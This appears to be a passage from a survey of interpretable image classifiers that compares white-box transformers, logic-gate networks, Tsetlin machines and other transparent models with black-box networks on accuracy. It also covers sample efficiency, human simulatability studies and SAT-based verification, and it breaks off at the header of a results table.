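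Yu and colleagues trained four sizes of CRATE on ImageNet-1K, then fine-tuned them on CIFAR. They list two ordinary vision transformers (ViTs) for comparison.

| Model | Parameters | ImageNet-1K | CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Tiny | 6.09 million | 66.7% | 95.5% | 78.9% |
| CRATE-Small | 13.12 million | 69.2% | 96.0% | 81.0% |
| CRATE-Base | 22.80 million | 70.8% | 96.8% | 82.7% |
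| CRATE-Large | 77.64 million | 71.3% | 97.2% | 83.6% |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.72 million | 71.5% | 96.6% | 81.8% |
| ViT-Small | 22.05 million | 72.4% | 97.2% | 83.2% |

On ImageNet, CRATE scores 4.8 points lower than a ViT of similar size for the tiny models and 1.6 points lower for the larger pair. CRATE-Large scores slightly lower than ViT-Tiny despite having more than thirteen times as many parameters.

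The ViTs are also weak for their size. DeiT-S, which is about as large as ViT-Small, reached 80.4% in experiments by Wightman and colleagues, 9.6 points above CRATE-Base. The 1.6-point gap may be a fair estimate of the accuracy lost to the derivation under modest training, but it understates the gap to a well-trained black box.

The CIFAR scores depend heavily on pretraining. Hu and colleagues trained the smallest CRATE on CIFAR alone, with basic augmentation, and it reached 86.7% on CIFAR-10 and 62.4% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 score is about seven points below ResNet-110's.

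### Later models in the family

CRATE-α (2024) changed the sparse-coding step and the training recipe. *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that these changes made the design scale substantially better to large vision tasks, so CRATE-Large's 71.3% shouldn't count as the limit of the approach.

The Token Statistics Transformer (ToST) introduced a different attention step at the end of 2024. Ordinary attention compares every pair of tokens, which means 38,416 comparisons for the 196 patches of a typical ImageNet input. ToST first estimates how strongly each token belongs to each subspace. It then averages the squares of the tokens' values along each direction and shrinks directions with small averages more than those with large ones. In simple units, the shrinkage is 1/(1 + average square), so it is 0.5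 for an average square of 1 and 0.1 for an average square of 9. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens instead of its square.

*Interpretable and Sparse Linear Attention with Decoupled Membership-Subspace Modeling via MCR2 Objective* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports ImageNet accuracy of 65.4% for a ToST with 5.6 million parameters and 77.9% for one with 22.2 million. The paper's variant, which learns the memberships separately from the subspaces, reaches 66.9% and 79.0% at nearly the same sizes. The larger variant is 1.4 points below DeiT-S. It and the larger ToST are both well above CRATE-Base, although the training recipes differ. The small ToST is slightly less accurate than CRATE-Tiny.

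Bai and colleagues removed the dictionary and moved the overall spread, R(Z), from the network into the training loss. For this they used LeJEPA, a method that learns from unlabelled images by pushing their features to spread equally in every direction. They prove that this distribution also maximises R(Z) when the features' total variance is fixed, though the two objectives aren't identical. They then apply a standard optimisation method to the remaining terms to derive layers made of attention and simple thresholding.

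| Model | Parameters | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE | 21.92 million | 96.01% | 81.04% |
| Attention-only model, Bai and colleagues | 14.84 million | 95.25% | 80.26% |

Both networks were pretrained on ImageNet without labels, then fine-tuned on CIFAR. The new one is less than a point less accurate, with about a third fewer parameters. When Bai and colleagues pretrained on CIFAR itself and trained only a linear classifier on the frozen features, the two scored 88.88% and 89.18% on CIFAR-10. An earlier attention-only design, derived differently, scored 84.20% in the same test.

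That difference suggests the choice of derivation matters. But Bai and colleagues also replaced the corresponding blocks in ordinary ViTs with simple thresholding and trained them using a teacher network. The small ViT's accuracy on CIFAR-10 went from 93.58% to 93.67% with a third as many parameters. Much of the reduction in parameters therefore seems possible in black-box transformers too.

### Whether the layers improve the objective

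In a derived network, unlike an ordinary one, researchers can measure after each layer whether the objective has improved. Yu and colleagues did this with 1,000 ImageNet images. In trained CRATE models, both the coding rate within the subspaces and the share of nonzero entries mostly fell from layer to layer. The share of nonzero entries rose again in the last layer, which they attribute to the classifier. Untrained models did worse. The learned subspaces were also nearly perpendicular to each other, as the derivation assumes.

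Hu and colleagues tested the attention step alone by passing random tokens through twelve attention layers. Each layer raised the coding rate in its own subspaces, although the step is supposed to lower it.

The cause is an approximation in the derivation. The coding rate is a sum of terms ½ log λ, where each λ is at least 1 and grows as the tokens spread out. Near λ = 1,

log λ ≈ (λ − 1) − ½(λ − 1)²

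Reducing the whole expression makes λ smaller. CRATE's attention comes only from the second part, and because that part has a minus sign, reducing it alone makes λ larger. An approximation in Yu and colleagues' paper keeps some of the first part by multiplying the old tokens by a factor below 1 before adding the attention output. The finished layer drops that factor.

For the two patches with values 2 and 1, the coding rate is ½ log₂(1 + the sum of their squared values) when the step size and scaling factor are both 1, as in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

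| Update | New values | Coding rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 and 1 | 1.29 |
| Exact gradient step | 1.67 and 0.83 | 1.08 |
| Add the attention output | 3.88 and 2.73 | 2.28 |
| Subtract the attention output | 0.12 and −0.73 | 0.32 |
| Average the old values and the attention output | 1.94 and 1.37 | 1.36 |

Adding the output makes both values larger, so the rate rises even though the attention outputs themselves are close together. Averaging avoids most of the increase in this example but not all of it. (Bai and colleagues' layers use a weighted average of this kind, with a further correction. ToST subtracts, as a descent step should.)

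Hu and colleagues then trained four versions on CIFAR:

| Version | Attention step | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-C | As derived, with the output added | 76.87% | 43.40% |
| CRATE-N | As derived, with the output subtracted | 81.52% | 55.11% |
| CRATE-T | Output matrix transposed | 85.49% | 60.59% |
| CRATE | Separate learned output matrix | 86.67% | 62.40% |

Correcting the sign improves accuracy considerably, which is some evidence for the objective. But transposing the output matrix, which has no basis in the derivation, improves it more, and the original CRATE, with its extra learned matrix, is the most accurate. The version most faithful to the derivation is about five percentage points less accurate than CRATE on CIFAR-10 and seven on CIFAR-100. These gaps make it hard to credit CRATE's accuracy mainly to the compression argument.

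The whole layer improves the objective better than its attention step does alone. In untrained networks, Hu and colleagues found that the full objective improved over roughly the first nine of twelve layers and then got worse. They suspect that setting negative values to zero in the sparse step does some of the compressing. As training went on, however, the objective got worse at nearly every layer. They suggest that the untrained layers compress too much and discard useful information.

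This seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' finding that training helps, but the two groups measured different things. Yu and colleagues tracked how two separate terms changed with depth on ImageNet, while Hu and colleagues combined all three terms and compared the same layer at different stages of training on CIFAR. Comparing different layers is also a problem because each has its own subspaces. A lower coding rate after layer 6 than after layer 5 may only mean that it was measured along different directions. Hu and colleagues' attention test avoids this by measuring before and after each layer in the same subspaces.

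Hu and colleagues still think the objective measures something useful. Among CRATE networks trained with different settings, those with better values of the objective tended to have a smaller gap between training and validation loss. The rank correlation was 0.445, compared with 0.415 for the next best measure they tried. Adding the objective to the training loss raised CRATE's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.12 percentage points, or twelve test images.

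### What the learned weights detect

The longer CRATE paper calls a network white-box if "the motivation and structure of each network layer is well understood", which is a claim about design. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026), a textbook from the same group, extends this claim to ResNets and ordinary transformers, which it also interprets as step-by-step optimisation. By that standard, ResNet-50 would become partly white-box with no change to its weights.

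The smallest CRATE in Hu and colleagues' experiments has twelve layers. Each layer has six subspaces, each a table of 384 × 64 learned numbers, and a dictionary of 384 patterns, each a list of 384 numbers. The table for subspace 4 in layer 7, for example, is supposed to hold directions in which some group of patches varies, but a reader can't determine from the derivation whether that group consists of fur, wheels or something without a name. The model also isn't simulatable, because each image requires millions of multiplications.

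To find out what a subspace responds to, researchers have to look at images, as they do for any other network. The results so far are encouraging but imprecise. The longer CRATE paper reports that attention maps in trained models begin to separate objects from their backgrounds. In Liu and colleagues' model, patches from the foreground also cluster in particular subspaces. Such maps show where a group of patches lies, but not which properties the patches share that led the model to group them. Researchers had already found interpretable attention maps in ordinary vision transformers trained without labels, so these maps aren't unique to derived networks.

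## How the accuracy gap grows from MNIST to ImageNet

On MNIST, every family with a published score comes within about three percentage points of the best convolutional network. On photographs, the gaps range from less than a tenth of a point to more than fifty. The table gives the highest accuracy for each of the nine families on three benchmarks.

The default baselines are, for MNIST, the best single convolutional network (99.75%); for CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 (93.6%); and for ImageNet, a well-trained ResNet-50 and the transformer DeiT-S (both 80.4%). A model that contains or copies a particular network is compared with that network instead. BagNets and the pretrained CRATE are compared with a ResNet-50 trained in a similar way.

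| Family and best model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Black-box yardstick | Gap in points | Hand-designed inputs | Transparent part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear and quadratic: quadratic classifier | MNIST | 96.7% | 99.75% | 3.05 | no | every step |
| Linear and quadratic: linear classifier | CIFAR-10 | 41.0% | 93.6% | 52.6 | no | every step |
| Linear and quadratic | ImageNet | | | | | |
| Trees: deep forest | MNIST | 99.26% | 99.75% | 0.49 | no | every step |
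| Trees: deep forest | CIFAR-10 | 69.0% | 93.6% | 24.6 | no | every step |
| Trees | ImageNet | | | | | |
| Tsetlin machines: dropped clauses | MNIST | 99.45% | 99.75% | 0.30 | borderline | every step |
| Tsetlin machines: composite of 22 | CIFAR-10 | 82.8% | 93.6% | 10.8 | in 4 of 22 machines | every step |
| Tsetlin machines | ImageNet | | | | | |
| Logic gates: gate trees | MNIST | 99.35% | 99.75% | 0.40 | no | every step |
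| Logic gates: tables copied from a ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 95.66% | 96.81% | 1.15 | no | each table, but not the copied features |
| Logic gates: tables copied from a ResNet | ImageNet, 64×64 | 53.69% | 58.30% | 4.61 | no | each table, but not the copied features |
| Feature pipelines | MNIST | | | | | |
| Feature pipelines: stacked k-means patches | CIFAR-10 | 82.0% | 93.6% | 11.6 | whitening only | formula of each step |
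| Feature pipelines: Fisher vectors | ImageNet | 55.6% | 80.4% | 24.8 | yes | formula of each step |
| Scattering and kernels: fixed scattering | MNIST | 99.57% | 99.75% | 0.18 | yes | features, not the stored comparisons |
| Scattering and kernels: learned mixing | CIFAR-10 | 92.4% | 93.6% | 1.2 | yes | spatial filters |
| Scattering and kernels: learned mixing | ImageNet | 70.3% | 80.4% | 10.1 | yes | spatial filters |
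| BagNets | MNIST | | | | | |
| BagNets: 33-pixel patches, pretrained | CIFAR-10 | 91.3% | 97.0% | 5.7 | no | sum over patches |
| BagNets: 17-pixel patches | ImageNet | 56.5% | 76.1% | 19.6 | no | sum over patches |
| Readable final stages | MNIST | | | | | |
| Readable final stages: neural-backed tree | CIFAR-10 | 97.55% | 97.62% | 0.07 | no | last step |
| Readable final stages: neural-backed tree | ImageNet | 76.60% | 77.23% | 0.63 | no | last step |
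| White-box transformers | MNIST | | | | | |
| White-box transformers: CRATE-Large, pretrained | CIFAR-10 | 97.2% | 98.3% | 1.1 | no | purpose of each layer |
| White-box transformers: ToST variant | ImageNet | 79.0% | 80.4% | 1.4 | no | purpose of each layer |

Most of the models with small accuracy gaps on photographs use a learned backbone or a black-box teacher. Among models that are transparent at every step and use no copied features or hand-designed inputs, the best CIFAR-10 accuracies are 41.0% for linear classifiers, 69.0% for forests, 71.0% for gate networks and 75.4% for a single Tsetlin machine. These scores are 18 to 53 points below ResNet-110's, and none of these four kinds of model has a published accuracy on full-size ImageNet.

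Some entries in the inputs column are also borderline. For example, the Tsetlin chip for CIFAR-10 planned in *An All-digital 8.6-nJ/Frame 65-nm Tsetlin Machine Image Classification Accelerator* (2025) relies on adaptive thresholding. Its estimated accuracy is 79%.

### Percentage points and error ratios

In the first two rows, the gap is 17 times as large on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST when measured in percentage points, but smaller when measured as a ratio of errors. On MNIST, the quadratic classifier gets 330 of the 10,000 test images wrong and the convolutional network gets 25 wrong, a gap of 3 points and a ratio of 13. On CIFAR-10, the linear classifier gets 5,900 wrong and ResNet-110 gets 640 wrong, a gap of 53 points and a ratio of 9.

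The ratio of mistakes is misleading here because it cannot go as high on the harder benchmark. Random guessing makes 360 times as many mistakes as the best network on MNIST, but only 14 times as many as ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. The MNIST ratio is also less reliable because the best network makes only 25 mistakes, so five more or fewer would change it considerably.

The quadratic classifier covers 97% of the distance from chance to the black box's accuracy on MNIST, while the linear one covers 37% on CIFAR-10. By this measure the gap grows, even though the error ratio falls.

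### Gate networks beside plain neural networks

The rows of the big table mix different models, training methods and decades. *From MNIST to ImageNet* (Brändle, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) holds much more constant. It compares non-convolutional gate networks with plain neural networks, in which every unit reads all the outputs of the previous layer. Plain networks are black boxes, but like these gate networks they have no local filters reused across the image.

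Both kinds of network received the same binarised pixels. The gate networks had six layers of 64,000 gates, and the largest plain networks had three layers of 1,024 units. A negative gap means the gate network was more accurate.

| Dataset | Classes | Gate network | Plain network | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 97.84% | 97.44% | −0.40 |
| KMNIST | 10 | 95.12% | 93.86% | −1.26 |
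| EMNIST-Balanced (letters and digits) | 47 | 80.30% | 80.85% | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50.88% | 49.87% | −1.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 22.54% | 22.77% | 0.23 |

The CIFAR differences are about as large as the variation between training runs, so replacing weighted sums with logic gates apparently doesn't reduce accuracy here. But both kinds of network recognise photographs poorly.

Coarse inputs lower the accuracy of gate networks and plain networks by similar amounts. On Fashion-MNIST, turning each pixel into one bit lowered the gate network's accuracy from 88.9% to 78.4% and the largest plain network's from 89.0% to 77.7%. Some of the accuracy loss that people attribute to the transparency of logic-based models may therefore come from coarse inputs.

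Gate networks no longer tie with plain networks on ImageNet-32. With up to 100 classes, gate networks with 256,000 gates per layer came close to a plain network with 512 units per layer. With more classes, none of the gate networks that Brändle and colleagues tried matched it, and doubling each layer to 512,000 gates made no significant difference.

They give two reasons for the gap. Photographs in one class vary more than digits do, and each output of the gate network depends on very little of the image. A gate takes two bits as input, so the maximum number of image bits it can depend on doubles with each layer, reaching 2⁶ = 64 in the sixth. With three thresholds per colour value, an ImageNet-32 image has 9,216 bits, so each output uses at most 0.7% of them, while a unit in the plain network uses them all.

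This can't be the whole explanation, because CIFAR images also have 9,216 bits and the gate networks still performed competitively on them. The number of outputs per class may matter too. With 64,000 outputs and ten classes, each class has 6,400 outputs, which together can cover the image many times over. With 1,000 classes, each has only 64 outputs. If so, however, doubling the layers should have helped more than it did. A deeper network would test the effect of the 64-bit limit directly, since each extra layer doubles it, although Brändle and colleagues note that depth makes training harder. The convolutional gate network that Petersen and colleagues designed for CIFAR-10 has 23 layers of logic, so gate networks in general aren't limited to 64 bits.

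### Black boxes without local filters

Transparent classifiers may have low accuracy because they are transparent or because they lack shared local filters. Plain networks help to separate these causes because they are opaque but also lack such filters. If transparency were the main problem, plain networks should do well.

In *How far can we go without convolution*, Lin, Memisevic and Konda (2015) tried to improve the accuracy of fully connected networks on CIFAR-10. They whitened the images, inserted narrow linear layers between the wide ones, and first trained each layer to reconstruct its input without labels. Their best network reached 69.6%, compared with 63.9% for the best earlier result of this kind. Scrambling the pixels in the same way in every image wouldn't have changed that score. Training a similar network on flipped, rotated and shifted copies raised it to 78.6%, still 15 points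 below ResNet-110.

Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) repeated the exercise with modern training in *Scaling MLPs* and knew of no earlier published ImageNet result for a plain network. The empty cells for linear classifiers and trees are therefore less surprising, because researchers had mostly stopped trying to classify images from unstructured pixels, even with black-box models.

| Dataset | Plain, no augmentation | Plain, augmentation | ResNet-18, augmentation | Gap with augmentation | Plain, pretrained |
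|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 58.1% | 75.4% | 93.2% | 17.8 | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.5% | 50.4% | 75.6% | 25.2 | 82.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 8.9% | 31.2% | 68.9% | 37.7 | 73.1% |
| ImageNet | 8.7% | 31.7% | 69.7% | 38.0 | 51.5% |

The gap between two black boxes more than doubles from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, so transparency can't cause this growth. ResNet-18 had the advantage of using the original images, while the plain networks used 64×64 versions. This difference probably matters little on ImageNet, where a wide residual network reached 67.7% accuracy at 64×64.

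For the last column, Bachmann and colleagues trained a larger plain network on ImageNet-21k (about 12 million images in 11,000 classes), then fine-tuned it on each dataset and averaged its predictions over 100 random crops of each test image. On every dataset except ImageNet itself, the extra data let it beat a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. Data augmentation was essential, since a smaller network pretrained without it reached only 69.9% on CIFAR-10, below the 75.4% that a plain network reached with augmentation and no extra images.

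Brändle and colleagues also added filters to a transparent model by training convolutional gate networks. With the best training setting for each network type, accuracy rose from 54.7% to 65.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.9% to 31.0% on CIFAR-100.

Shared filters clearly matter, but they don't explain the whole gap. Even with filters, the best gate network trained on thresholded pixels is still 22 points below ResNet-18. The remaining gap could come from coarse inputs, the difficulty of training logic, or transparency itself. The lookup tables copied from a ResNet make it likely that logic can express an accurate classifier, but training on pixels hasn't found one.

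### Why convolution needs fewer examples

A large enough plain network can compute anything that a convolutional network can, by setting most of its weights to zero and making others equal, so convolution's advantage must come from training. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) proved this for some artificial tasks in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*

The proof uses a symmetry. Suppose we replace each pixel value with a fixed mixture of all the pixel values in the image, chosen so that distances between images stay the same. (Mathematically, this rotates the list of pixel values, not the picture.) A plain network with random Gaussian starting weights and standard gradient descent will do exactly as well on the mixed data as on the original. Because this training treats real images and their mixed versions alike, the network needs enough examples to rule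 out all the mixed versions of a task.

A simple task shows how the symmetry can reduce accuracy. Each image has 784 pixels, all zero except one, which is +1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that pixel. A convolutional network can apply the same weight to every pixel and add up the results, so a single example is enough to set the sign of that weight. A learner with the symmetry makes predictions that depend on the new image only through its inner products with the training images. If the new image's nonzero pixel was zero in every training image, all these products are zero whether the pixel is +1 or −1, so the learner can do no better than chance. After 392 examples, at least half the pixels have been zero in every training image, so the learner gets at least a quarter of the labels wrong on average.

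The main theorem has a larger difference. The label is now the sign of

(x₁² + … + x_{d/2}²) − (x_{d/2+1}² + … + x_d²)

where d is the number of values in the image. A plain network needs on the order of d² examples, while a convolutional one needs a number that doesn't grow with d. The label is a quadratic form, and mixing the inputs can turn it into one with weights on nearly all pairs of pixels, which gives some intuition for the square. From MNIST to a cropped ImageNet photograph, d² grows almost 37,000-fold. Nobody should read that as a forecast for real photographs, but it does suggest why ignoring the layout of an image becomes more expensive as images get bigger.

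Some training methods, such as the optimiser Adam, lack the full symmetry but still treat all pixels alike. Li and colleagues prove that such methods can need on the order of d examples where convolution needs a constant number. The result should also apply to ordinary decision trees and forests, since scrambling the pixels doesn't affect how they learn.

Convolution applies small filters (locality) and reuses them at every position (weight sharing). In *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020) argue that locality is the key property. In their task, the label depends on k neighbouring bits at a fixed but unknown position. An image of 784 bits in a row has 775 groups of ten neighbouring bits, but about 2 × 10²² groups of any ten bits. A fully connected network initially treats all these groups alike, and in the hard cases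 its training signal is almost zero, so gradient descent gets stuck unless the network is enormous. Networks with local filters but no weight sharing do just as well as convolutional networks on this task. The theorem concerns the computation needed to learn the task, not the number of training examples.

That is partly because the pattern never moves. Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, let it appear in any one of k patches, each with d values, and filled the other patches with noise. They also criticised the task of Li and colleagues because its label comes from comparing two halves of the input, which isn't much like finding a cat. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the noise level, the numbers of examples for a 28×28 image cut into 16 patches of 49 pixels are:

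| Network | Order of examples | With k = 16 and d = 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | at least k²d | 12,544 |
| Local filters, no sharing | at most k(k + d) | 1,040 |
| Local filters, shared | at most k + d | 65 |

Learning is harder for a plain network by one factor of k because it must find the patches, and by another because it must learn the pattern separately in each. Local filters remove the first factor, and sharing them across patches removes the second. Convolutional Tsetlin machines and gate trees remove both while keeping their rules readable.

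### Other causes

The number of classes seems to matter less than how similar they are. Brändle and colleagues made artificial data in which each class has between 5 and 40 fixed bits out of 784, and the rest are random. Their larger gate network still beat the plain one when there were 2,000 classes. When they merged several datasets of letters, digits, Japanese characters and clothing into one with 67 classes, the two networks again scored almost the same, at 83.4% and 83.5%. But BagNet-17's accuracy gap was far wider on all thousand ImageNet classes than on ten easily distinguished ones.

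A gap can open without higher resolution. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-32 images are the same size, yet the gate networks fell behind only on ImageNet-32. Higher resolution can still widen a gap if only one model benefits from it. For example, it helps wide residual networks a lot but hardly helps linear classifiers.

There is more direct evidence that object position contributes to the gap. Plain networks, like linear classifiers, have trouble when an object's position varies between images. Averaging over 100 crops, some of which put the object nearer the centre, raised the pretrained plain network's accuracy by 8.2 points on ImageNet but only 1.3 on CIFAR-10, where objects are usually centred. Bachmann and colleagues conclude that plain networks struggle to locate the object. The crops also change how much background is visible, so the test doesn't separate the effect of position from that of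 background.

Unequal tuning is the hardest cause to measure. In the gate networks' training, one number controls how strongly vote differences affect the predicted probabilities. Changing it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 37.8% to 54.7%. The best value for CIFAR-10 worked poorly on CIFAR-100, so using a single default can make a model look much worse than it is. For Tsetlin machines, Helin and colleagues report about eight hours of training on one graphics processor for each of the two settings they compared. Researchers have spent years refining how convolutional networks are trained.

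More work on transparent models would probably raise their scores, but simply making them larger gives diminishing returns. In Petersen and colleagues' 2022 experiments, the last doubling of the number of gates raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.7 points. Park and colleagues found a similar plateau when they widened convolutional gate networks. Nobody seems to have given a transparent model and a convolutional network the same tuning budget on photographs, so it is unknown how much of the gap comes from less tuning.

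## Whether a person can follow a transparent image classifier

People accept lower accuracy from a transparent classifier partly because they expect to be able to follow its decisions. The strictest test, Lipton's simulatability, requires that a person could do the whole calculation by hand.

### How long one decision takes by hand

The table lists the number of steps for one image and the time a person would need to do them at one step per second. Few people could keep up that pace for an afternoon.

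| Model | Steps for one image | Time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with ten levels, MNIST | 10 comparisons | 10 seconds | 87.3% |
| Tsetlin machine, 500 clauses per class, MNIST | 5,000 clauses | 1 hour 23 minutes | 97.4% |
| Linear classifier, MNIST | 7,840 multiplications | 2 hours 11 minutes | 88–93% |
| Small gate network, CIFAR-10 | 48,000 gates | 13 hours | 51.3% |
| Kernel regression, CIFAR-10 | 10 million multiplications | 116 days | 91.2% |
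| Convolutional Tsetlin machine, 8,000 clauses per class, MNIST | up to 28.9 million clause tests | 11 months | 99.3% |
| Largest gate network, CIFAR-10 | 61 million gates | 1.9 years | 86.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 3.8 billion multiply-adds | 120 years | 80.4% |

The steps aren't equally hard. Working out one gate is easier than multiplying by 0.0137, and a clause counts as one step even if it joins dozens of literals, though a reader can stop at the first false one. The figure for kernel regression excludes computing the similarities to a million training images, which takes much longer than the steps counted.

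Only the tree takes what most people would call a reasonable time to follow, and it mislabels one digit in eight. The small gate network, which Petersen and colleagues trained in 2022, would take a person 13 hours to follow, and its answer would be wrong about half the time.

People also make mistakes. Someone who gets 99.9% of steps right has a 99% chance of finishing the tree without a mistake, but only about a 0.04% chance of finishing the linear classifier without one. But a single mistake in a long sum rarely changes the label, whereas one wrong comparison in a tree sends the image down the wrong branch.

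### Experiments with people

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, measured how well people can follow a classifier. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had really tried. Each participant worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a very small neural network, and had to give each model's new answer after one input changed slightly. The data were invented tables, not images, with two to five numbers per case, and every answer was yes or no.

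| Model | First answer right | Answer after the change right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

These scores are low for such small models. More than a third of people got the logistic regression wrong, even with five inputs or fewer and a worksheet that set out each multiplication. Slack and colleagues dropped their planned data with ten inputs, far fewer than the 784 in an MNIST digit, because people in the pilot studies took too long.

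Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs for each prediction. People took longer when there were more operations, and some spent over half an hour on a neural network. People's accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose only for trees. The other two types of model covered narrow ranges of operation counts that didn't overlap, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of operations from that of the type of model. Slack and colleagues cautiously suggest that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations. By their method of counting, a path through ten tests takes 32 operations, so the small MNIST tree would be within that limit and every other model in the first table would far exceed it.

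Slack and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Lage and colleagues, in which 900 people worked with sets of logical rules. More complex rules slowed people down but did not significantly affect their accuracy. This is mildly encouraging for Tsetlin machines, although no one in those experiments worked with as many as 5,000 clauses.

People who can predict a model's output may still not notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some people saw the model's weights and others saw only its output. The model used either two features or eight, and its predictions were practically identical in all versions.

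People who saw two weights of a model that predicts apartment prices were best at predicting its output. People who saw eight were the worst, worse even than people who saw none. The last apartments in the test had one bedroom and two or three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so three bathrooms added $1.05 million and made the predicted price far too high. In the first experiment, and in a second with prices a tenth as high, people who could see the weights corrected the three-bathroom price less than people who couldn't.

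The effect disappeared in the third experiment, in which people wrote down their own estimate before they saw the model. It came back in the fourth, except among people who saw a warning that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights distracted people from the apartment. The problem could easily be worse with an image classifier, which displays far more than eight weights, but the study was about apartment prices and nobody has shown that the result carries over to images.

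Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran 19 studies with 50 people each, using photographs of birds and images from ImageNet. A BagNet chooses the class whose heatmap has the highest total, so in one task they showed people a BagNet's heatmaps for four classes, without the class names, and asked which class the model had chosen. For comparison, other people did the same task with Grad-CAM, which only estimates what an ordinary network used.

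| Heatmap | Birds, model right | Birds, model wrong | ImageNet, model right | ImageNet, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | 50.4% | 30.0% | 46.8% | 34.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 69.2% | 53.6% | 48.0% | 35.6% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The exact heatmaps were no easier to use than the estimated ones, and on birds they were much harder. Kim and colleagues suggest that a BagNet's heatmaps for its leading classes look much alike. People have trouble telling which of four similar heatmaps has the highest total, though a computer can do it easily.

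The explanations were also too convincing. When people saw one bird prediction with its BagNet heatmap, they believed 75.6% of the correct predictions and 57.6% of the wrong ones. Participants still valued explanations enough that, on average, they would switch to a model without them only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones. For comparison, ResNet-110 is 18 points more accurate than the best single Tsetlin machine on CIFAR-10.

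None of these three experiments tested a classifier that works on single pixels, and most participants were online workers rather than experts. The six ophthalmologists who used a sparse BagNet in 2025 became faster and more accurate, but they already knew what a lesion looks like.

### Whether a pixel can be part of an explanation

It can be argued that even a person who had time to follow the classifier and made no mistakes would not understand its decision, because pixels are the wrong kind of thing to use in an explanation.

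Park and colleagues' network for CIFAR-10 compares each colour value with 31 thresholds, so one pixel becomes 93 bits and one small photograph becomes 95,232. A gate in the first layer might check whether "the red value here is above 88, and the green value two rows down is not above 144". This rule accurately describes what the classifier computes, and anyone can check whether it holds for a photograph, but it gives no reason to think the photograph shows a dog. A white dog, a cloud and a dinner plate can all make a pixel bright, and switching on a lamp changes thousands of pixel values without changing the dog. By contrast, "It has a wheel" is a reason to say "car", and it would remain one if the car moved or the light changed.

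This matters less when combinations of pixels have a meaning that single pixels lack, as they often do on MNIST. The sparse oblique trees check for recognisable strokes, a Tsetlin clause can describe part of a ring, and the eigenvectors of a bilinear network look like pieces of digits. This works because the digits are centred and have only two important shades. In photographs, the same part of an object can produce a huge variety of pixel patterns, so no short list of pixel conditions is enough to identify an ear, for example.

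Replacing pixels with larger units doesn't automatically help people follow a classifier, as the *HIVE* experiments with ProtoTree show. ProtoTree is a decision tree in which each node checks whether the image contains something similar to a small patch from a training photograph, such as a piece of wing. The version for birds has 511 decision nodes and paths of up to ten steps, which overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so Kim and colleagues asked participants to make only the last two decisions. Participants reached the right class out of four 33.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

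The participants had trouble with the model's measure of similarity rather than with the tree. They scored 86.5% on questions about a simple example tree, but their similarity ratings had almost no correlation with the model's (0.06). *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the study hid the model's similarity values and didn't follow the model's actual procedure. That is a fair criticism of the 33.8% score, but it does less to answer the low correlation, because a person who has to be told which patches are similar is accepting the model's output more than following its reasoning.

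### Proofs by computer

The best reply to the argument about pixels is that complete access to the rules is useful even if nobody understands them. A computer can check every step, whether or not the steps mean anything to a person.

Researchers usually use a SAT solver to prove that a classifier never makes a certain mistake. A SAT solver is a program that determines whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The researcher writes the classifier as a formula, adds the condition that the mistake happens, and runs the solver. The mistake is impossible if no combination makes the formula true; otherwise, the solver returns one that does as a counterexample.

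For example, suppose a Tsetlin machine has three input pixels, a, b and c. The clauses "a and b" and "b and c" each add a vote for "line", and the clause "not b" subtracts one. The image 1 1 1 gets two votes, and the solver looks for a single pixel change that would bring the total to zero or below. Changing a or c leaves one vote, but changing b removes both votes and triggers the negative clause, for a total of −1, so the solver would report b.

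*Truth-Table Net* (Benamira, Peyrin and Hooi, 2022) describes a convolutional network designed so that a program can convert it into logical formulas. According to *Neural Network-Based Rule Models With Truth Tables* (2023), each filter takes at most nine bits, so a program can list all of its possible inputs (at most 512) with their outputs and shorten the list to a logical rule.

In *Verifying Properties of Tsetlin Machines*, Przybysz, Bhattarai and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of proof on 200 binarised MNIST images. They checked whether flipping up to one, three or five pixels could reverse the result from the clauses for the digit shown. The solver had 300 seconds for each image.

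| Flips allowed | 500 clauses per class: settled | 500 clauses per class: proved safe | 2,000 clauses per class: settled | 2,000 clauses per class: proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
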